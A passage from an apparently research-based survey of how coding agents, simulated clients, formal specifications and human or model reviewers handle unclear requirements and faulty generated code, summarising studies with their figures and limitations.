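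The agents also differed in what they asked. In a version of the test that required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the project before asking roughly four questions per issue, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked roughly six, including some it could have answered from the code, and obtained only slightly more information than Claude. Some other agents asked about technical details that a person reporting a bug would probably not know.

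### Simulated clients and real ones

The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* knows every requirement from the start, answers immediately and never loses patience. A second model also checks the client's replies before the agent sees them, whereas a real client's mistakes go uncorrected. The second model sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of those were wrong, and fewer than 60 were still wrong after revision.

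*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users differ from people. In the study, 451 people and 31 models played customers in the same 165 airline and shop service tasks, with the same customer-service agent. The models were more cooperative, gave complete information earlier and showed less uncertainty, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. The people were also acting from a script, so customers with a real problem may differ from the models even more.

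If the same is true of software clients, Luna's 49% is too high for real commissions. But real clients, unlike the simulated one, can volunteer a forgotten requirement or try out an early version. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, and some clients may not have thought of them until then.

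Asking the client can't reveal a requirement that the client doesn't know about. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. A module that follows the request exactly will charge those customers twice. The owner hasn't read the logs, so the agent has to find this out itself.

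In 100 real sessions with coding agents, the researchers found that 56% of the opening requests left out something that later proved necessary. Users later added useful requirements, and an agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project itself. The researchers then built 64 tasks like the payment example, in which the user doesn't know some of the requirements but the project contains evidence of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64.1% of the tasks at the first attempt when the request stated everything, and 10.9% when it stated only what the user knew. In 21 of 100 failed runs they examined, the agent ran a check that displayed the fault but still submitted four versions without fixing it.

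## Formal specifications that describe the wrong problem

Unlike tests, which check a program on a sample of inputs, formal verification covers every input. A programmer, or increasingly a model, writes a specification in a precise logical language, and software called a verifier tries to prove that the code always meets it. But the verifier compares the code only with the specification, so if the specification leaves out something the user wanted, the proof can be valid even though the program is wrong.

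The specification of a function usually has two parts. The precondition describes the inputs the function has to handle, and the postcondition describes what must be true of the output. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the postcondition for the output *r* is only that the numbers are in ascending order:

*r*[*i*] ≤ *r*[*j*] whenever *i* < *j*

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The remedy is to require the output to contain the same items as the input, but even that needs careful wording. Here are three possible outputs for the list [3, 1, 3]:

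| Output | In order | Same values as the input | Each value as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

Only the last condition, combined with the order, rules out every wrong answer.

Another of their examples is a function that should remove the front element of an array. The postcondition, in the verification language Dafny, is:

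`ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]`

For the array [5, 6, 7], the specification requires the output [5, 6], although the user wanted [6, 7]. Verification will therefore accept a program that removes the wrong end and reject one that does what the user asked. The Dafny part of the benchmark has 182 examples in which the description and the specification disagree, and the code passes verification in all of them.

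Those mismatches are deliberate, so they don't show how often generated specifications are wrong. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications for 3,037 programming problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Every specification had to pass tests and a review by other models. The researchers then read 300 of them closely and found errors in 21. Trying to prove the accompanying programs correct exposed one more, bringing the error rate to about 7%. Each specification had a logical version and a version that a computer could run, with a proof that the two agreed. In nine of the faulty specifications, the proof was valid but both versions contained the same misunderstanding.

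The rate of faulty specifications can be much higher. The vericoding benchmark tests whether models can write verified programs. Amster and colleagues report that its creators read the specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the original task.

### Right answers to the wrong problem

Models also write specifications for solvers, programs that take a formal description of a problem and work out the answer. A wrong description gets an exact answer to a different problem. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, measured how often this happens in logic (does a conclusion follow from some premises?), constraint solving (find a schedule that obeys certain rules, for instance) and planning (find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal). These are the first attempts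 of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined:

| | Attempts | Wrong | Wrong, but ran | Share of wrong attempts that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 5,020 | 1,088 | 957 | 88.0% |
| Constraint solving | 346 | 220 | 86 | 39.1% |
| Planning | 600 | 187 | 187 | 100% |

The share is lowest in constraint solving because the models often wrote descriptions that the solver could not run. This share may also be an underestimate. In one of the two constraint benchmarks, 45 of the 63 problems ask for any solution that obeys the rules, and an attempt counts as right if the solver finds a solution in the required format. A description that omits a rule makes a solution easier to find, so the scoring could miss the omission.

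In planning, 116 of the 187 failures occurred because the benchmark's software had garbled the text of 58 problems about robots that paint floor tiles. It put the robot's name where the tile's should be, as in "The robot is at tile robot1", and it swapped the tiles in every sentence about which was above or to the right of which. The models followed this text and described a mirror image of the intended floor. When the researchers corrected the 58 problems, Haiku solved 52 and Sonnet 49. The other 71 failures had other causes, and all of those specifications ran too.

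A solver's error messages are no help once a description runs. The obvious alternative is to have the model review its own work, but it then has to find the mistake using the same text that it misread before. Vaccarino and colleagues replaced the review with fixed checks:

1. The model writes a description and the solver runs it.
2. Software checks the description without using a model or the right answer. For example, it checks whether the number of objects matches the number in the problem's text. If the solver finds no solution, the software removes one block of rules at a time to see which one causes the conflict.
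3. The model receives the specific faults and rewrites the description.
4. The software keeps the new version only if it runs and has fewer faults by the same checks. Otherwise it restores the old one.

One of the problems was the puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The model's description required the boat to finish on the far bank but had it change sides eight times, which returns it to the starting bank. The solver reported only that no solution existed. The software found that removing the rule about the boat changing sides made the puzzle solvable, and passed this to the model. The model then corrected its description to have seven crossings between the eight stages, and the solver found the answer.

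Across four models and five benchmarks, this method raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 percentage points over the first attempt and 8.7 over self-review. It broke 1.3% of the descriptions that were already correct, while self-review broke 11.8%. For the two Claude models, average accuracy rose from 78.6% to 88.8% in logic and from 39.2% to 59.9% in constraint solving, but only from 68.9% to 70.2% in planning, where the garbled problems limited any method to 80.7%. Generating three first attempts and choosing among them helped much less, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. On one logic benchmark, Sonnet's three attempts disagreed on only 7 of 500 problems.

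The method's main weakness is that the generated description can leave out a condition, as in the sorting example. In one logic problem, there are six types of wild turkey, and Tom is a wild turkey but not one of the first five types. He must therefore be the sixth, an ocellated turkey. The generated description included the rule that every bird of each type is a wild turkey, but not the rule that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. The solver correctly reported that the conclusion did not follow from this description. The checks found no fault because every rule in the description was true.

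### The case for checkable intent

Lahiri argues that models should close the gap between what users mean and what programs do by turning requests into specifications that software can check, a task called intent formalisation. For example, a user might ask to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Most models keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], but the user may want to drop every repeated number, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A single test with the expected answer specifies which result the user wants.

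Tests are the easiest specifications to write. Postconditions that the program checks as it runs take more effort and apply to any input that comes up. Specifications that a verifier proves for all inputs take more effort still. The most ambitious option is a specialised language for writing specifications complete enough that software can generate the program from them. Lahiri's colleagues at Microsoft used such a language to produce verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats. The level of formality can depend on the stakes, so a team might write a few tests for a small script and reserve full proofs for code that handles payments.

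There is some evidence that generated specifications are useful. On a benchmark of real bugs in large Java projects, postconditions written by models caught only one bug in eight, but these included some that an established tool had missed.

Lahiri would judge a specification by two properties. It is sound if it accepts correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. Tests can measure both before any code exists, because the specification should accept each test's expected output and reject an altered version of it. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share, and experts rated it "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and forbade repeats. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the right answer, [2, 3], but also an empty list. Replacing a one-way implication (`==>`) with a two-way one (`<==>`)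 fixes this by also requiring every shared element to be in the result.

This check still needs tests with the right expected answers. Lahiri acknowledges that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is correct, and calls validating specifications the central bottleneck.

### Approving and rejecting tests

TiCoder, the system mentioned earlier that asks users about proposed results, puts this idea into practice. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) describe it in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*. Unlike an agent that questions a client in words, it asks about concrete inputs and outputs:

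1. The user describes a function, and a model writes several candidate programs and tests.
2. The software runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user approves the test, rejects it, or replies that the function need not handle that input.
5. The software discards the programs that contradict an approval or rejection, then asks about another test or stops.
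6. The user receives the remaining programs, ranked by how many tests they pass, together with the approved tests.

In the third step, a test's score is the size of the smaller group of programs divided by the size of the larger. In a version of the researchers' example, the user wants a function that returns True only for two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. Program 3 is correct.

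| Proposed test | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aa_bb" gives True | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives True | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives True | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

The user should reject the first two tests. Rejecting the second leaves only Program 3, while rejecting the first leaves two programs, so the system would have to ask another question. Asking about the third test would not rule out any programs. Without any answers, the system would rank Program 1 first because it passes every test, including the two wrong ones.

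Fakhoury and colleagues tried the system with 15 people, nine of them from academia, although Lahiri calls them all professional developers. For each task, participants had to find the one correct program among five generated ones. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw only the programs and 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests. They also reported less mental effort with the tests (28 against 45 on a 100-point scale), and their times did not differ significantly. Part of the gain came from having fewer programs to read, because the researchers had chosen tests that eliminated one or two of the wrong ones.

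In a third version, participants had to supply the expected output themselves, and the success rate was 64%, not significantly different from 40%. In one test, the expected output was the first number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Half of the participants answered 3, but the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw the test with the answer 0 already filled in approved it. The researchers note that people might equally have approved a 3. If a participant gives a wrong answer, the system discards every correct program.

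The researchers also simulated a user who always answered correctly. On a set of short Python problems, one answer raised the share that GPT-4 solved from 67.1% to 81.6%. Real users could gain at most this much on those problems, and newer models would start from a higher baseline. Like ClarifyGPT, the method depends on the candidate programs disagreeing.

### Whether people notice a faulty specification

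A postcondition is shorter than the code it describes, which suggests it should be easier to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, could do this. The participants saw short functions, each with a description and a generated postcondition. They had to assume that the code was right and judge whether the postcondition was correct.

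They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. Experience made no measurable difference. Plain English explanations did not help overall. Those that left out part of the postcondition made people more confident than no explanation did (4.25 against 3.99), but no more accurate.

The largest difference was on a function called `common`, which, like Lahiri's example, returns the elements that two lists share. Only 10% noticed that the incorrect postcondition would reject a right answer whenever the first list contained a shared element twice. The correct postcondition, which 92% recognised, was:

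`assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))`

An empty result also always satisfies this specification. The specification is sound but incomplete, and the study counts it as correct because it never rejects a right answer. The 49% therefore measures how often people notice wrong conditions, not missing ones.

The evidence on missing conditions is weaker. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but for the correct postconditions, the ratings were only weakly related to the share of planted bugs each postcondition could catch (a rank correlation of 0.18). In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. Those who spotted an omission often did so by comparing the description with the postcondition clause by clause.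 One noticed that a postcondition lacked "the requirement that they are all integers". Such a comparison can reveal a missing requirement only if the description mentions it.

The experiment had no group that judged the code alone, so it doesn't establish whether a postcondition is easier to judge than a program. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the postconditions, but a newer model's mistakes would not obviously be easier to see. The results also cast doubt on studies that only ask people for their opinion of a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones, which could mean that the generated specifications were good or that the students missed the faults.

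One response is to make specifications easier to read. *FlowCheck* (2026) describes a language for people who can't program that covers only what users of a web application can see and do. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formal language close to English to express requests to configure computers, and the user is supposed to confirm the formal version. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved 83% of the correct programs correct and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Those figures don't measure how well users can spot a wrong specification.

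Councilman and colleagues also explain why a readable specification can still be incomplete. Let *U* be the set of programs the user would accept and *S* the set of programs that meet the specification. Even if the specification captures the request perfectly, one can only expect that:

*U* ⊆ *S*

A request to create a file at a certain location leaves out the file's contents and owner. A program that gets these wrong still satisfies the specification, so a verifier will accept it even though it doesn't do what the user wanted.

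Models can help check a specification against the conditions that the request mentions. Amster and colleagues had one model translate a specification into English without seeing the request, and a second model compare the translation with the request. This method scored between 87.9% and 93.1% in four formal languages, where the score is the average of the share of right specifications accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A single model that saw the request and the specification together scored between 79.6% and 84.0%. The two-step method missed more errors when the translator could see the request, presumably because the translation drifted towards what the user had asked for. But with the strongest judge they tried, a single model given the same written guidance did about as well as a version of the two-step method.

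For the shop's discount, such a comparison could reveal that a specification takes $10 off instead of 10%, but not that gift cards should be exempt, because the owner never mentioned them. The owner would probably reject a test in which a $200 gift card costs $180. But TiCoder would propose that test only if a model generated it, and would score it above zero only if at least one candidate program charged full price for the card.

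## Whether people find errors in code that looks right

In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers missed about half of the incorrect postconditions they judged. Postconditions are specifications, though, and most reviewers read programs. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find faults in a program they wrote themselves, one they made with a model, and one they had never seen.

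### Planted faults

The study recruited 38 students, academics and professional developers, and its analysis covers the 35 who finished. Each participant read the descriptions of three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They wrote a program for one task by hand, produced a program for another with the help of a chat model (Qwen3-32B), and only read the description of the third. The experimenter tested both programs, and participants revised them until they passed.

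Up to this point, participants believed that the study was about code quality and developer efficiency. The experimenter then planted four faults in each of their two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. The faults were small edits that still let the code compile, such as a number off by one, a plus changed to a minus or a reversed condition. In the shop's program, such an edit would turn `goods > 100` into `goods <= 100`. Participants had the task description next to the code, but could not run the code or look anything up.

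| | Written by hand | Made with the model | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent on the program | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Marked places that had no fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The adjusted times account for differences between participants and tasks. The statistical tests cover only these times, not the share of faults found. Participants needed 52% less time per fault in the program they had made with the model than in the unfamiliar one (p < 0.001). They needed another 22% less in the program they had written by hand, but this difference is only just significant (p = 0.043). The shares of faults found in the hand-written program and the one made with the model differed by 8.5 percentage points, or 12 faults out of 140.

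Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they found 59.3% of the faults they caught in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% of those they caught in the code made with the model. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall as much as understanding.

The model still saved time overall, even though participants spent an extra half-minute looking for faults. Programming took 14 and a half minutes on average with it and almost 25 minutes without it. But participants missed more faults when they used the model. Those who relied on it most, using more of its code and pasting more of the task description into their prompts, also took longer to find each fault, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one of them described stopping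 once the tests passed and leaving any problems for later.

Another participant found the unfamiliar program easier to follow than the generated one and took this as evidence that human code is easier to understand, although a model had written both.

### Why reviewers probably miss more in practice

A developer who reviews a coding agent's patch is in much the same position as the participants were with the unfamiliar program, where they missed a third of the faults. But the participants knew that one short function contained several faults. A reviewer at work usually doesn't know whether a patch contains any, and may reasonably stop looking after two minutes without finding one.

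The faults also came from the experimenter damaging a working program, not from the model, so they may clash with the lines around them. But when a model misreads a request, the rest of its code can follow the same misreading. The ten failed patches for Astropy added a warning where the tests required a removal, and a reader who looked only for inconsistent lines could easily have approved them.

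The task descriptions also helped participants by specifying what each program should do. Real requests, like the shop owner's, often specify this only partly.

Faults were harder to find in the experiment than they would be at work, where reviewers can normally run the code and some of the planted faults would have caused a crash. Reviewers who know a project well can also be strict. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, though nobody knows how many faults they missed.

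It is unclear how the results would change with a stronger model. Qwen3-32B failed the grading task on its first attempt in all ten of the researchers' trials, so participants often had to work on its code before it passed. A better model would give them less reason to study the code, but its code might be closer to what they expected and therefore easier to check.

### What developers say they do

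Those participants read the code because that was their task, but *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) asked 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them software engineers, what they normally do with generated code. Only 25.0% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it straight away. The most common check was to run the code and look at the output (73.3%), which does not catch silent failures. Only 26.7% used unit tests, and 20.7% had a colleague review the code.

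About half of respondents with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line, compared with about one in ten of those with less experience. The more experienced group had only 41 people.

All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had at least once accepted generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is little evidence of how often it happens, because a respondent who had accepted one such bug in several years would also answer yes. Nearly every programmer has also accepted faulty code from a colleague at some point.

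Respondents who said they read more carefully also reported accepting faulty code less often (a rank correlation of −0.53). Both answers are self-reported, so they depend on the respondent's memory and self-image, and Latif and colleagues point out that general conscientiousness could explain part of the link. The survey therefore can't show how many bugs careful reading prevents.

The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small web application with their own tools. Some read every generated file before running anything, while others judged the program almost entirely by what appeared on the screen. One developer stopped the agent partway through because its reasoning was going wrong, but later could not find a small bug in the finished code.

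When the researchers asked the developers to explain or change part of the application, those who had written or deliberately read that code went straight to the right file. So did two who had typed very little, because their teams had given the agent written rules that made it organise code in a familiar way. This suggests that a developer can be familiar with code without having written it. The researchers measured how quickly the developers found their way around the code, but not how many faults they found.

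### Code with a machine's name on it

If developers expect generated code to contain errors, labelling it as generated might make them check it better. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested how such a label changes the way people read code. They had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, which came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021. In two of the files, comments attributed certain passages to a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others.

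Reviewers looked longer at a passage when it had the label. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one complicated passage of 25 lines and about 5 seconds, or a third, on another of six lines. It made little difference on the shortest passages.

The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. The label did not change the length of the jumps, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on one indirect measure. Someone who reads a passage twice may make jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, so the extra time could still have been useful.

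Twenty of the 32 said the label had not changed how they judged the code. The other 12 looked for different things, depending on what they expected from a model. Those who trusted models looked mainly for poor style, while those who did not trust them concentrated on the logic. One test manager, who expected fewer logical errors from a model than from a person, reported paying little attention to the labelled code, but the eye tracker showed that this reviewer had spent more time on it. Such mismatches are another reason to be cautious about surveys of reading habits.

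Fourteen reviewers used the prompt, and seven of them treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between it and the code. In one labelled function, the prompt asked for a conversion from Celsius to kelvin and the code did this, but the function's description said Fahrenheit. A reviewer who has the prompt can tell that the description is wrong rather than the code. Comparing the code with the prompt can also expose a misreading of the request, which is hard to see from the code alone, so Khojah and colleagues recommend that programming tools keep prompts available to reviewers.

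### Security patches with a false label

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, also used misleading labels, but asked people to choose between patches. Their analysis covers 79 Master's students and 14 professionals. Participants picked the better of two patches for each of four real security holes in Java projects. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them change their minds. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all the patches.

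| Supposed author of the chosen patch | Students who switched | Professionals who switched |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 10 of 158 choices | 2 of 28 choices |
| A language model | 30 of 158 choices | 2 of 28 choices |

Overall, participants abandoned 17.2% of their choices when the label named a model and 6.5% when it named a person. The professionals showed no difference, but there were too few to rule one out. Most participants ignored the label, and in nearly three quarters of their explanations they did not comment on it.

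The experiment can't show whether people detect errors, because every patch had passed the relevant tests and a manual check by the researchers. Switching did not change how safe the result was. One participant appears to have wrongly rejected a patch, explaining that its filter could "probably be bypassed", although the researchers had checked that the patch fixed the vulnerability.

The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for the students, and commented more on good coding practice. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals assumed the patches were correct because they knew the patches had passed the tests. That assumption did no harm here, but reviewers who made it about SWE-bench patches would accept many wrong ones.

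### Starting from a model's review

Many teams now have a model comment on a patch before a person reviews it. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how this affects the person's own review. Twenty-nine developers, all but one professionals, wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems.

Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started with a review by ChatGPT (then using GPT-4), which they could edit, cut or add to. For the last third, the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers told them that software had generated it.

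| | No review supplied | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the supplied review (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the developer's final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems in the final review (typical share) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that developers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported about four more problems per review, but no more of the problems planted in the code. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The average was 2.2 for planted problems, 1.6 for other problems ChatGPT found, and 1.8 for other problems people found without help. The additional reports were therefore mostly minor points, such as a suggestion to add comments to code that was already easy to follow.

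One serious problem that ChatGPT missed was in a program for converting numbers. The program was supposed to output hexadecimal, which uses base 16, but it used base 8, so it would turn 255 into 377 instead of FF. The failure is silent because 377 looks like a valid hexadecimal number.

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers added hardly any. Working alone, they typically found half. If they had also found half of what ChatGPT missed, their final reviews would have contained about 71%:

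42% + 58% / 2 = 71%

The problems ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers who had ChatGPT's review commented mostly on the places it pointed to, while those without one differed much more in where they looked. The researchers conclude that the review narrowed the search, and suggest showing it only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.

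The result is imprecise. The study's statistics are consistent with ChatGPT's review having anywhere from halved to doubled the odds of finding a planted problem. The severity ratings support calling the planted problems serious, but most concerned maintenance, such as duplicated code. Only about a quarter to a third were faults in what the program did, so the study gave reviewers few silent failures to find.

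Neither kind of supplied review saved time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code. When the supplied review was complete, they kept nearly all of it, so they were willing to accept correct findings from software. Today's models write better reviews than GPT-4 did. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model caught 71.9% of known bugs, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. This leaves fewer faults for a person to find, but nobody has repeated Tufano and colleagues' experiment to see whether people still search less for the rest. The first developer complaint listed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey about AI in code review, is that AI comments did not catch all the important issues.

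### Automation bias

A common explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms known from fields such as aviation. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow its advice when that advice is wrong.

The experiment with ChatGPT's reviews fits the first form, since developers found few problems beyond those on the list. It fits the second less well. The developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points, but the researchers planted no false ones, so we can't tell how many bad suggestions the developers would have followed.

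One of Latif and colleagues' respondents described the second form. The model's explanation sounded so confident, with a tidy list of the special cases it covered, that the respondent skimmed the change and merged it. The respondent said, "The confident tone did the reviewing for me". About a third of the respondents agreed with statements describing similar behaviour.

The safety report cites a randomised experiment outside programming in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion marked as coming from AI if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The finding about effort is relevant to code, where a reviewer may need an hour to confirm that a suspicious line is wrong.

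Other results show distrust of machine-written code. Reviewers looked longer at code labelled as machine-written, and students were more likely to abandon a patch when they thought a model had written it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in real projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Reviews of AI-written code also took 11.8% more rounds of discussion than reviews of human code. The low adoption rate shows that developers don't accept whatever a model proposes, although the suggestions may also have been worse.

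These findings conflict less than they seem to. A reviewer can be suspicious of generated code and still search only where an automated review points. Suspicion doesn't guarantee that reviewers find errors either, since the students who switched patches gained nothing, and nobody measured whether people who looked longer at labelled code found more faults.

People also miss many faults for reasons other than trust. Oertel and colleagues' participants missed the most faults in a program they didn't know, although no machine had told them it was correct. One developer whom Latif and colleagues watched accepted code that seemed doubtful because the company charged for every piece of generated text, and discarding it would have wasted money. Warning this developer not to trust the model would not have changed that decision.

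The evidence for automation bias is also weaker among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. Professional developers reviewing code are such experts, but they had little at stake in these experiments because nobody was going to use the programs.

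A direct test would give reviewers the same faulty code with and without a label saying a machine wrote it, and count the faults they find. Khojah and colleagues had nearly all of this setup, with planted faults in all four files and labels that alternated between reviewers. But they were studying how people read code, so they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and did not count the faults found. In *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026) plan to interview 20 to 50 professionals about how they check generated code. The interviews may explain why people stop checking when they do, but won't measure what they miss.

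## Whether models find errors in code that looks right

Three experiments from autumn 2026 seem to disagree about how well models review generated code. Models that reviewed short functions caught about 99% of the faulty ones. On real pull requests, the best agent found 72% of the known bugs. A model that read trading programs accepted all 175 silent failures that researchers gave it.

A reviewer can pass a faulty program (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). The share of faults caught is not enough to judge a reviewer, because a model that rejected every program would catch them all.

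### Correct programs that models rejected

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python functions met their written requirements. Each of the 737 tasks had a correct function and a faulty one, and the models could not run either. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected function.

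The models rejected many correct programs, usually more when they had to write more. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and 87.9% with the longest. Across all five models, faulty logic was the main complaint in 48.2% of the explanations for these rejections, often with no example of an input that would make the program fail. In another 14.1%, the model had made up a requirement.

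Some of these complaints were justified. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that many of the programs labeled correct were wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A model that rejected this program was right, but the original scoring counted the rejection as a mistake.

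The MBPP files contained tests that the checking code never ran, so every program that loaded counted as passing, including 252 of the faulty ones. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 tasks. Eight programs labelled correct were defective, and together they appeared 46 times. Another 28 programs labelled faulty differed from a correct one only in their indentation, which the prompts told the models to ignore.

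Farrag corrected the labels in two steps, first with stronger tests and then by checking disputed programs against the written requirements. These are the average rates of false rejection at each stage:

| | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
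| Farrag's models, disputed labels checked | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The largest drop, from 60.7% to 20.3%, came before any labels were corrected. Newer models are the most likely reason, but Farrag also used different settings, and the last two rows include Java programs. The final rates may be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so a defective program that every model accepted could still be counted as correct.

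False acceptance was 1.0% with the short prompt and 0.8% with the long one. If a team submitted 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, the model would wrongly reject about 3.3 of the 90 correct programs with the short prompt (3.7%) and about 5.3 with the long one (5.9%).

| Per 100 programs, 10 of them faulty | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
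| Faulty programs accepted | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | none requested | 9.2 |

The team gets two more false alarms but also about nine working repairs. It should still test each repair before using it, because 29% of the "fixes" to correct programs failed their tests or did not run. The share of rejections that are wrong also depends heavily on how common faults are. If only one program in 100 were faulty, nearly four in five rejections would be wrong even with the short prompt.

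### Known bugs in real pull requests

To test models on larger changes, Yang and colleagues built *CRBugBench* from 1,000 pull requests to 98 open-source projects. Each pull request introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Reviewers noticed half of the bugs before the change was merged, and people reported the other half afterwards. The agent gets the project, the change and its description, but is not told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three other models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug.

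The main score is recall@5:

recall@5 = pull requests whose known bug is among the first five findings / all pull requests

Claude Opus 5 scored 71.9% in July 2026, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had noticed, but only 64.2% of those they had missed.

This score does not measure false alarms. An agent that reports the real bug and four imaginary ones gets the same credit as an agent that reports only the real one. Every pull request in the benchmark has a known bug, and nobody scored the other findings, some of which may be real bugs that people missed. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, so even when it found the known bug, a developer would have about five others to check.

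Longer lists of findings also explain part of the improvement. Opus 4.6 wrote only two or three findings per review, so it rarely used all five that recall@5 counts. If only the first finding counts, the average score rose from about 36% to 42%, compared with a 24-point gain in recall@5. The later findings did identify real bugs, but they also meant more reading.

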